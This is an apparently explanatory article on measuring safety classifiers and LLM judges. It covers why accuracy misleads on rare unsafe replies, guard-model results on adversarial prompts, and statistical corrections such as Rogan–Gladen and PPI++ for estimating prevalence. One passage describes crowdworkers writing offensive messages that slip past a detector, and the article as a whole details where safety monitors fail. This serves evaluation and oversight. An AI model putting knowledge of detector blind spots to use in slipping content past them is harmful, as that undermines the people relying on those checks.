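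At that share, the test set held roughly 395 inappropriate replies. The forest missed about 72 of them and wrongly flagged about 87 others, which together make up nearly all of its 160 or so errors. It almost never confused neutral with appropriate replies, and its success on this easier part of the task raises its overall accuracy. A designer who only wants to find inappropriate replies should compare the forest with a program that never flags anything, which would be right about 78% of the time.

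The two models also differed in their mix of errors, despite nearly equal accuracy. RoBERTa missed about 86 inappropriate replies and wrongly flagged about 72, roughly the reverse of the forest's errors. A designer who wants to catch as many inappropriate replies as possible would prefer the forest, while one who wants fewer false flags would prefer RoBERTa. The test is too small to make either choice safe, since a gap of about 14 misses could easily be due to chance.

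The forest's results imply a kappa of about 0.85 with the agreed labels, compared with 0.795 between the two annotators, so it appears to meet the informal version of the human-level standard. But agreed labels are easier to match than one person's labels, and both kappas cover all three classes together, so they can't show whether a person working alone would also miss 18% of the inappropriate replies.

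### Averages that bring the problem back

Han and colleagues knew that their classes were unequal. To adjust for this, they weighted each measure by the number of replies in each class when they reported overall performance. For recall, this adjustment changes nothing. The recall of a class is the number of correct labels in it divided by its size. Multiplying by the size cancels the division, so the weighted average is

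(sum of correct labels in all classes) / (number of replies)

which is accuracy again. The large classes count for more, as they did before.

The mistake is easy to make with standard software. The documentation for *recall_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, describes the "weighted" option as a way "to account for label imbalance", but also notes that weighted recall equals accuracy. Weighted F1 behaves in nearly the same way. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, groups F1 weighted by class size with accuracy, and adds that correcting an error can lower this weighted F1. With the class shares worked out above, the forest's weighted F1 is 0.91, the same as its accuracy.

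An unweighted average treats every class equally. Opitz shows that unweighted average recall equals the accuracy the detector would have if all classes were the same size. The forest's unweighted recall is (0.819 + 0.928 + 0.955) / 3 = 0.901, and RoBERTa's is 0.892. The unweighted average is an improvement, but the forest's is still well above its recall in the weakest class, 0.819, because the other two classes are easy. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with a larger gap, using 100 items in three classes. Accuracy is 80.0% and unweighted recall is 74.4%, but only the 50% recall in the weakest class shows where the errors are.

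Opitz found the same problem in a competition to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked 37 systems by unweighted average recall. One of the two joint winners scored 68.1%, with recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for the three classes. The fifth-placed system scored 66.9%, with recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Which of these two systems is better depends on how much the second class matters, so it can't be decided from average recall alone.

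Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made an early case for separate figures in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They trained two detectors of offensive messages on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. About 9% of the test comments were offensive. Weighted F1 was 94.8% for the simpler detector and 96.7% for the one built on BERT, a neural language model. On the offensive class alone, F1 was 71.4% and 83.4%, a gap of 12 points rather than 2. Dinan and colleagues preferred the offensive-class figure because weighted F1 mostly reflects performance on safe messages.

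They then asked online workers to write offensive messages that the better detector would pass as safe, and mixed the successful ones with nine times as many harmless messages. Because every offensive message in this test had already fooled the detector, its F1 for the offensive class was zero, though its accuracy could still have been as high as 90%.

### Seven guard models on the same replies

A much larger study shows how little we can learn about current detectors from their accuracy. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-SafeQA, a Chinese test of both chatbots and the detectors that check them. It starts with 538 questions and statements about risky subjects and adds 8,877 adversarial versions of them, designed to draw unsafe answers. Four chatbots answered both sets, and seven guard models labelled the replies. The main comparison uses the replies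 to the adversarial versions.

To produce the reference labels, three language models labelled each reply, and a fourth decided the cases where they disagreed. None of the four is among the seven models under test. Three safety experts checked 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases where all three models differed, and their verdicts replaced the models' labels. Most labels therefore rest on models alone, and a mistake that the models share could go uncorrected.

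After Yang and colleagues set aside the replies with disputed labels, 35,043 remained, of which 7,040 (20.1%) were unsafe. A program that labels every reply safe would therefore be 79.9% accurate. Qwen3Guard appears twice in the table below, once with its middle verdict counted as safe and once with it counted as unsafe.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
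| Label everything safe | 79.9% | 0% | 100% | undefined | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle verdict safe | 83.6% | 45.4% | 93.2% | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| MD-Judge | 83.1% | 46.8% | 92.3% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 82.7% | 63.5% | 87.6% | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| WildGuard | 82.1% | 23.1% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.1% | 43.1% | 91.9% | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 80.7% | 25.7% | 94.4% | 53.1% | 34.6% |
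| Qwen3Guard, middle verdict unsafe | 80.1% | 60.2% | 85.1% | 50.3% | 54.8% |
| PolyGuard | 33.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 13.7% | 20.8% |

Apart from PolyGuard, the models range from 80.1% to 83.6% in accuracy and from 23.1% to 63.5% in recall. WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard differ by only 0.6 points in accuracy, but they make different errors. WildGuard misses about 5,400 unsafe replies and wrongly flags about 870 safe ones, while YuFeng-XGuard misses about 2,600 and wrongly flags about 3,500. Accuracy counts each miss and each false flag as one error, so the two models' error totals are almost the same.

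Some simple arithmetic explains why so many scores sit just above 79.9%. Compared with labelling everything safe, a detector gains one correct answer for each unsafe reply it catches and loses one for each safe reply it flags:

accuracy − accuracy of "everything safe" = (hits − false flags) / number of replies

A detector is more accurate than the program that flags nothing only if its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of its flags are correct. When Qwen3Guard's middle verdict is counted as unsafe, its precision is 50.3%, so its accuracy is barely higher than that program's, although it catches 60% of the unsafe replies. Counting the middle verdict as safe raises accuracy by 3.5 points but misses about 1,040 more unsafe replies. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose the second setting without seeing that increase.

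PolyGuard is the exception, because its accuracy of 33.6% does show that something is wrong. Its recall is about the same as Llama Guard 4's, so reporting recall alone would make the two look equal. They differ in specificity, since PolyGuard flags 69% of the safe replies. Yang and colleagues attribute its errors to a tendency to call replies unsafe, but this doesn't explain why it flags safe replies more often than unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing at random.

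Mistakes in the reference labels could shift all these figures. Some detectors may also use a definition of "unsafe" closer to the one behind C-SafeQA, which would raise their recall. But these problems don't weaken the point about accuracy, because both measures come from the same replies and labels.

LLM judges can have the same profile as WildGuard on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied judges of feedback on school pupils' computer programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If one piece of feedback in ten were invalid, a judge at those limits would be about 89% accurate, while a program that accepted everything would be 90% accurate.

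The adversarial questions in C-SafeQA make unsafe replies far more common. On the original 538 questions and statements, the four chatbots gave unsafe replies 0.93% to 3.35% of the time, so labelling every reply safe would be 96.7% to 99.1% accurate. Even those questions were about risky subjects, and Yang and colleagues included no ordinary, harmless ones.

The next table shows how accuracy changes with the share of unsafe replies. It assumes that each detector keeps the recall and specificity it had on the adversarial set, although error rates can vary between kinds of reply.

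| Share of unsafe replies | Label everything safe | WildGuard | YuFeng-XGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 98.0% | 95.4% | 87.1% |
| 20.1% | 79.9% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 75.5% |

WildGuard's accuracy rises from 60% when half the replies are unsafe to 95% when only 2% are, with no change in the detector. The ranking by accuracy also reverses. The detector that catches the most unsafe replies ranks first when half are unsafe, but the program that catches none ranks first when 2% are.

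### When accuracy is the right measure

The ranking at 2% looks absurd, but it follows from an assumption that is sometimes reasonable. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, defend accuracy for cases where a miss and a false flag do equal harm. The total cost of a detector's errors is

total cost = (cost of a miss × misses) + (cost of a false flag × false flags)

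If missing an inappropriate reply is as harmful as flagging an acceptable one, the detector with the highest accuracy does the least harm, because it makes the fewest errors. This is true even when one class is much larger than the other. Lombardo and colleagues argue that always predicting the larger class is not wrong in itself, and that accuracy is misleading when one kind of error is much more harmful than the other.

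Lombardo and colleagues give an example with 100 items, 20 of them positive. A program that never flags anything is 80% accurate. A program that catches 15 of the 20 positives and wrongly flags 30 of the other 80 items is 65% accurate. If a miss is nine times as serious as a false flag, the first program's 20 misses are equivalent to 180 false flags, while the second program's 5 misses and 30 false flags are equivalent to 75. Lombardo and colleagues propose weighting each item by how serious it would be to get it wrong. This "weighted accuracy" is about 31% for the first program and 71% for the second. It equals ordinary accuracy when both kinds of error are equally serious.

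The same calculation shows when each C-SafeQA detector would be worth using. Suppose that 2% of replies are unsafe and the error rates stay the same. In 1,000 replies, WildGuard catches about 4.6 of the 20 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 31 safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard catches 12.7 and wrongly flags 122. Flagging nothing is the best choice if a miss is less than about 6.6 times as bad as a false flag. WildGuard is best between 6.6 and 11.3 times, and YuFeng-XGuard is best above that.

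How serious a miss is compared with a false flag depends on how the detector is used. If a flag makes an interview chatbot rephrase its reply, a needless rephrasing may be about as annoying as an awkward remark, and accuracy is a fair measure. If a flag sends the reply to a human reviewer, a false flag wastes a minute of the reviewer's time, while a miss may leave dangerous instructions in front of users. A developer who reports only accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which is hard to defend in the second case.

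Accuracy can also be defended on test sets with balanced classes. At a prevalence of 50% it is the plain average of recall and specificity, so a high score is impossible unless both are fairly high. More generally, the worst case for recall is that every error is a miss, which gives a guaranteed minimum:

recall ≥ 1 − (1 − accuracy) / prevalence

On a balanced set, an accuracy of 95% guarantees a recall of at least 90%. WildGuard's accuracy of 82.1% at a prevalence of 20.1% is compatible with any recall from 11% to 100%. Accuracy can still be informative about a rare class if it is high enough. At a prevalence of 2%, an accuracy of 99.8% also guarantees a recall of at least 90%, but few detectors come close to that accuracy.

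For any published test, readers can check whether this defence applies. *SafeRoute* (2025) lists the number of safe and harmful items in six test sets for guard models. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Test set | Safe | Harmful | Accuracy of labelling everything safe | Recall guaranteed by 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 329 | 273 | 54.7% | 78% |
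| WildGuardMix-p | 945 | 754 | 55.6% | 77% |
| OAI | 1,158 | 522 | 68.9% | 68% |
| XSTest | 368 | 78 | 82.5% | 43% |
| WildGuardMix | 1,407 | 282 | 83.3% | 40% |
| ToxicChat | 4,721 | 362 | 92.9% | 0% |

An accuracy of 90% on HarmBench is good evidence that a classifier detects inappropriate replies, but the same accuracy on ToxicChat is no evidence of this, so averaging accuracy over the six sets would mix scores that mean different things. Even a high score on a balanced set doesn't guarantee that most flags will be correct in use, where inappropriate replies are rarer.

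### What a class-by-class report needs to contain

Recall and specificity have a practical advantage over accuracy and precision, because a reader can adapt them to a different prevalence. Opitz shows how to predict precision for a new collection of replies. The developer runs the detector on the collection, notes the share it flags, and estimates the prevalence. Then

precision = recall × prevalence / share flagged

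If YuFeng-XGuard's recall is 63.5% and it flags 13.5% of a new set of replies, of which 2% are unsafe, about 9% of its flags are correct. This estimate assumes that recall stays the same on the new replies. Nobody can predict recall from an old precision figure in the same way.

Reporting only one of the two figures can mislead, as PolyGuard's recall showed. A low false positive rate is just as easy to misread, since a detector can achieve it by flagging very little. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, therefore highlights the lowest false positive rates only among guard models with a recall of at least 0.5. Under that rule, WildGuard would not qualify despite its specificity of 96.9% on C-SafeQA, and only YuFeng-XGuard and the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard would.

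*CourtGuard* (2026) treats avoiding misses as the top priority for moderation systems. Alongside recall and precision, it reports F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall twice the weight of precision. On the C-SafeQA results, F2 would be 0.27 for WildGuard and 0.62 for YuFeng-XGuard. F2 still fixes in advance how much misses count relative to false alarms, and a developer may weigh them differently. Balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing between judges, and Cohen's kappa involve choices of their own.

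Yang and colleagues suggest that a report on any safety detector include at least its recall on unsafe replies, its false positive rate on safe ones, its precision, the treatment of middle verdicts and the share of replies for which it gave a usable answer. They also ask for disagreement with the reference labels to be broken down by category of harm and type of question. The share of usable answers matters because their calculations excluded unreadable outputs. NeMo Guard produced 625 of these, and an operator would have to decide whether to show users the corresponding chatbot replies.

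The raw counts belong in the report too, since they show how much evidence supports each figure. C-SafeQA has 7,040 unsafe replies to its adversarial questions but only 39 to the original ones. If a detector caught 60% of those 39, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 74%. Its accuracy on all 2,152 replies to the original questions would look far more precise, because nearly all of them were safe.

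## The case for correcting a detector's counts with human labels

A developer who wants to measure how common inappropriate replies are can use a detector's recall and specificity to correct its count. People label a small calibration sample, and the developer uses their labels to estimate the detector's error rates, then corrects its count on a much larger collection. Supporters of this approach don't ask whether the detector is as good as a person.

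### From the flagged share back to the prevalence

A detector's flags fall partly on inappropriate replies, at a rate equal to its recall, and partly on acceptable ones, at a rate of one minus its specificity. The share of all replies that it flags is therefore

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The detector in the running example has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If 2% of replies are inappropriate, it flags 6.5% of all replies (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05). That is more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags are false.

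At a prevalence of 20%, the same detector flagged exactly the right number of replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that every imperfect detector has one such break-even point, where misses and false flags cancel out:

break-even prevalence = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − recall)]

The break-even point here is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. The raw count is too high below this point and too low above it. A chatbot that rarely gives inappropriate replies will therefore usually look worse than it is.

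To undo the error, the developer solves the first equation for the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. The denominator is Youden's J. In the example, the formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.02, the true prevalence.

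The correction gives the true prevalence here because the recall and specificity are exactly right. In practice they are estimates, and when prevalence is low, a small error in the specificity causes a large relative error in the corrected prevalence. The next table applies the formula to the same flagged share, 6.5%, with slightly different error rates.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
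| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 3.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.8% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the estimated prevalence by 1.3 points, while an error of ten points in the recall changes it by at most 0.3 points, because the specificity applies to 98% of the replies and the recall to only 2%. If the assumed specificity is below 0.935, the formula returns a negative prevalence.

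The problem gets worse as the target gets rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, overestimating the specificity by 0.0075 percentage points would double the estimate from a detector with a J of 0.75.

### How uncertain a corrected count is

Three of the numbers in the formula come from samples, so each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine them in one variance. With "inappropriate" as the positive class, it is

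variance = (A + B + C) / J²

- A = flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / number of replies that only the detector labelled
- B = (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of acceptable replies in the calibration sample
- C = prevalence² × recall × (1 − recall) / number of inappropriate replies in the calibration sample

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate. Without this adjustment, a detector that made no mistakes in a small calibration sample would appear to have an error rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

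Suppose the detector labels 100,000 replies and people label a random calibration sample of 1,000, of which 20 are inappropriate. Without the small-sample adjustment, the estimate is 2.0% plus or minus 1.9 points, or 0.1% to 3.9%. About 92% of the variance comes from the specificity, 6% from the recall and 1% from the flagged share. Running the detector on another million replies would cost little but would barely narrow the interval, so a more precise estimate requires more human labels.

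If the developer can choose how many replies of each class to include in the calibration sample, some splits are better than others. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten replies per class to get rough error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels so that

inappropriate / acceptable ≈ [flagged share / (1 − flagged share)] × √[(1 − recall) / (1 − specificity)]

For the detector in the running example, at 2% prevalence, a sample of 1,000 replies under this rule would have 122 inappropriate and 878 acceptable replies. An equal split would raise the variance by about 70%. A purely random sample, with 20 inappropriate and 980 acceptable replies, does as well as the recommended split because the rule uses the flagged share as a stand-in for prevalence, and here the flagged share is three times too high. With either sample, most of the labels go to acceptable replies,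 which is the opposite of what a researcher needs when testing whether a detector can find inappropriate ones.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge that caught 70% of incorrect answers and accepted 90% of correct ones. For each of 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, they ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 answers labelled by the judge alone and a calibration sample of 200. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the raw count almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

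Lee and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, decided the same comparisons, and the researchers estimated how often each of six chatbots beat its opponents. They calibrated on a random 10% of the votes and repeated the split 100 times. Correction reduced the average error for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were wide, with average lengths of 0.18 to 0.27, so a chatbot that won half its comparisons might be reported as winning from 40% to 60%. The data concern preferences, and the win rates were not far from one half, so they don't test the method on a rare class.

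### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator goes through the recall and specificity separately. A different method skips them and measures only how far the detector's count is off overall. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few direct measurements. Applied to a detector, prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the prevalence as

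flagged share in the large collection − (flagged share in the calibration sample − inappropriate share in the calibration sample)

If the detector flags 6.5% of the calibration sample and people label 2% of it inappropriate, the detector overcounts by 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting 4.5 points from the 6.5% flagged in the large collection gives a corrected estimate of 2%.

PPI makes no assumption about how the detector works or what kind of mistakes it makes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this among the method's main strengths. The basic version does require the calibration sample and the large collection to come from the same population of replies. A developer comparing five chatbots therefore needs human labels on a random sample of replies from each one.

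Plain PPI has a weakness, which is that a poor detector can make the estimate less precise than the human labels would be by themselves. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the detector counts:

inappropriate share in the calibration sample + λ × (flagged share in the large collection − flagged share in the calibration sample)

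With λ at 0, the estimate is the share of replies that people labelled inappropriate. With λ at 1, it is plain PPI. The method sets λ from the data to minimize the variance, so a detector that adds little information gets a weight near zero. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe the result as essentially never worse than either extreme.

A slightly unlucky calibration sample shows how the methods differ. Suppose people again find 20 inappropriate replies in 1,000 and the detector catches 16 of them, but it also flags 59 acceptable replies instead of the expected 49. Chance often produces a difference that large. The detector has now flagged 7.5% of the calibration sample and, as before, 6.5% of the large collection.

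| Method | Estimate (true prevalence 2%) |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.21) | 1.8% |
| PPI | 1.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.6% |

Ten extra false flags cut the Rogan–Gladen estimate by two thirds. The PPI estimate shifts by the full one-percentage-point difference between the two flagged shares, and the PPI++ estimate shifts by about a fifth of it.

### How many human labels each method needs

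Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally. For yes-or-no labels and large random samples, PPI++ with the best weight has a smaller variance than PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the detector is perfect. Two other estimators they studied, including maximum likelihood, match PPI++ in large samples, and no well-behaved estimator can do better without further assumptions.

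Their variance formulas also show how many replies people must label. The next table applies these formulas to the running detector, assuming a random calibration sample and an unlimited number of replies labelled by the detector. "Within 1 point" means a 95% interval of plus or minus one percentage point.

| Method | Prevalence 2%, within 1 point | Prevalence 20%, within 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
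| Human labels alone | 750 | 680 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3,400 | 530 |
| PPI | 1,960 | 340 |
| PPI++ | 620 | 300 |

When 20% of replies are inappropriate, all three correction methods reduce the number of human labels needed, and PPI++ reduces it by more than half. At 2% prevalence, PPI++ saves less than a fifth of the labels, and the other two methods do worse than ignoring the detector. Most of the same detector's flags are false at this lower prevalence, so the number of flags is a poor guide to the number of inappropriate replies.

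Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own method. They worked out when a corrected count is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels on a random sample. For the detector in the running example, it is more precise only if the prevalence is between about 13% and 67%. If a detector's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 0.85 for correction to help at any prevalence at all, and above 0.98 for it to help at a prevalence of 2%. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, a test they consider easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

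Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,000 items, of which people labelled 20, 100 or 200. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When recall and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The simulations didn't include any prevalence below 10%, so they don't cover the rare case either.

Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes for calibration. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. In some comparisons, the raw count's 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals were reliable and 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

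The calibration samples held only 41 to 49 votes, and counting those votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. With judges this weak, correction protected against a wrong answer but was no more precise than the human votes alone. The guarantee that PPI++ is never worse than human labels holds for large samples, not for samples this small.

### Showing that a rate is below a limit

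Sometimes a developer only needs to know that the prevalence is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this that adjusts the limit instead of correcting the count. If at most 5% of replies may be inappropriate, the detector in the running example would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75% of the replies of a chatbot exactly at the limit. A chatbot passes if its flagged share is convincingly below 8.75%.

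How much lower depends on the calibration sample. If the detector labels 10,000 replies and people label 1,000, of which 20 are inappropriate, the flagged share must be below about 7.4%, so a chatbot with 6.5% of its replies flagged would pass. If the developer knew the detector's error rates exactly, any share below 8.3% would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap". A developer can narrow it by labelling more replies or by using reliable outside knowledge, such as earlier evidence that the recall is at least 0.8.

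Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies. The chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system stayed near the intended 5%. With a reliable judge, the test recognised safe systems much more often than a test on the human labels alone. PPI usually did better, although no practical method beat the ideal version of the test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues still prefer their own test because it shows the judge's recall and false positive rate, which a developer can use to choose a better judge.

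A calibration sample with few inappropriate replies weakens the test because it makes the recall estimate very uncertain. Feng and colleagues also warn that their formulas use a normal approximation that may be inaccurate when failures are rare. They suggest exact methods for such cases but do not test them.

### Reusing one calibration sample for several chatbots

Despite these results, the Rogan–Gladen estimator has an advantage when the calibration sample comes from a different set of replies than the one being measured. Suppose people labelled a sample last year, when 20% of replies were inappropriate, and only 2% of replies from a new version of the chatbot are. If the detector's recall and specificity are unchanged, it flags 20% of the old sample and 6.5% of the new replies.

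The Rogan–Gladen estimate for the new version is still 2%. In the old sample, 20% of replies were flagged and 20% were inappropriate, so PPI makes no correction and returns 6.5%. PPI++ with its usual weight, 0.75 here, is even further off at 9.9%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues where the true rate differs between the calibration sample and the new data, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased. On that basis, a developer could pay for one calibration sample and reuse it for every new chatbot.

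Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens if the detector's error rates aren't the same for every chatbot. When two chatbots share a calibration sample, the specificity cancels out of the comparison and leaves

estimated gap = (flagged share of A − flagged share of B) / J

The detector shrinks the true gap. Dividing by J corrects this, but it also enlarges any error in the flagged shares. With a J of 0.75 the error grows by a third, and with a J of 0.1 it becomes ten times as large. Fiedler proves that no estimator that shares calibration can avoid this. PPI++ works with a shared sample only if λ is set to 1/J, and it then gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

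If the developer measures the error rates on chatbot B and applies them to chatbot A, the estimate for A is off by

[prevalence of A × (recall on A − recall on B) − (1 − prevalence of A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / J on B

Suppose chatbot B gives 2% inappropriate replies and chatbot A only 1%, but A's style causes slightly more false positives, so the detector's specificity is 0.93 on A and 0.95 on B. The detector flags 7.7% of A's replies. If we correct that figure using B's error rates, the estimated prevalence is 3.6% for A, compared with 2.0% for B. The better chatbot appears nearly twice as bad because of a two-percentage-point difference in specificity. More data would narrow the interval around A's estimate but would not correct the error.

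### A reversed comparison on exam answers

Fiedler found such a reversal on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then judged whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct choice, without seeing the final choice. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

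The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. "Shared" means the calibration labels came only from Qwen's answers, and "separate" means each model had labels from its own answers. J is the same whether correct or incorrect answers count as positive.

| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
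| J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True gap | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw labels from both judges favoured Qwen. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Correcting the labels with the shared sample made the error worse. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was far ahead.

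Giving each model its own calibration labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the right winner with the same total number of labels as the shared method, but it estimated the gap at about three times its true size. Its interval with Mistral Large, from +6 to +24 points, narrowly excluded the true gap.

In maths, the two models were practically tied. The judges were better there, and their J didn't clearly differ between the models. Even so, the shared correction gave Qwen a lead, with intervals that excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth.

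Results on law questions show that a poor judge can still compare two models correctly. According to Mistral Large's raw labels, Gemma 3 and Qwen answered 72% and 70% of the questions correctly, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The raw gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly right because the two errors, each about 39 points, happened to cancel.

These results show that real judges can reverse a comparison, and safety detectors also make different errors on different chatbots. But the results come from exam answers by two small models, so they don't show how often a safety detector would reverse one.

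Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected figure. The first is J itself, with a confidence interval, since a low J makes every correction less reliable. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the two chatbots. If its interval excludes zero, using one calibration sample for both is hard to defend. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4, with both intervals well below zero, which is a clear warning against sharing a sample there.

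An interval for ΔJ that includes zero is weaker evidence, as Fiedler acknowledges. The maths comparison passed the check, but its corrected result was still wrong. The error formula shows that the check can also miss a problem when a change in recall offsets a change in specificity and leaves J the same. On engineering questions, Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but accepted slightly more of Gemma 3's correct answers. The interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction gave a gap of 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2. When inappropriate replies are rare, nearly all of the error comes from a change in specificity, so a developer should compare specificity on each chatbot directly.

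Checking ΔJ requires human labels for both chatbots, and collecting them is much of the work that sharing calibration was meant to avoid. Fiedler suggests that developers first check a detector on several chatbots and share calibration only if its error rates prove stable. If the checks fail, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most pleasing result.

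### A corrected count does not find the missed replies

All these methods correct a total and leave the label on each reply as it was. Suppose the running detector labels 100,000 replies, of which 2,000 are inappropriate. It flags 6,500, including 1,600 of the inappropriate ones. With a good correction, the developer could estimate that about 2,000 replies are inappropriate and, from the recall, that about 400 of those went unflagged. The developer still would not know which of the 93,500 unflagged replies those are, or which 4,900 of the 6,500 flags are false.

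The estimate can still help a developer decide whether to search for the missed replies. To find them, people would have to read about 230 unflagged replies for each inappropriate one they find, or the developer would need a second detector that catches what the first one misses.

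## The case that validation does not carry over to new replies

A developer who replaces raters with a detector, or who corrects the detector's count for its errors, measures its error rates on one set of replies and assumes that they hold on another. That assumption failed for Fiedler's exam judges, whose error rates changed from one model's answers to another's. Some researchers think this is normal. They consider a detector's agreement with people on one set of replies weak evidence about replies from another chatbot, on another topic, or in another language or style, so they think developers need to validate it again for each new use.

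Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, argue that researchers often treat LLM judges as validated by earlier studies and use them on new tasks without checking them again. Their argument comes from measurement theory, the part of social science that studies how to measure abstract things such as democracy. In measurement theory, a test is valid only for a particular use of its scores.

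### How a detector can agree with people for the wrong reason

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability from validity. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too many is reliable, because its readings are consistent, but not valid, because they are wrong. A detector is reliable if it gives the same reply the same label every time. It is valid if its labels depend on how inappropriate the reply is, rather than on some other feature that inappropriate replies often have.

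Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its labels with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human labels may be based on vague instructions, and that a high correlation doesn't show which feature of a reply the judge responds to.

Suppose a program flags every reply that doesn't contain an apology. The validation set has 100 harmful replies, none with an apology, and 100 harmless ones, of which 95 are refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". The program's recall is 1.0 and its specificity is 0.95. The developer then applies it to a newer chatbot that tends to give safe, partial answers instead of refusing. Only 30 of 100 harmless replies from this chatbot contain an apology, so the program's specificity falls to 0.30.

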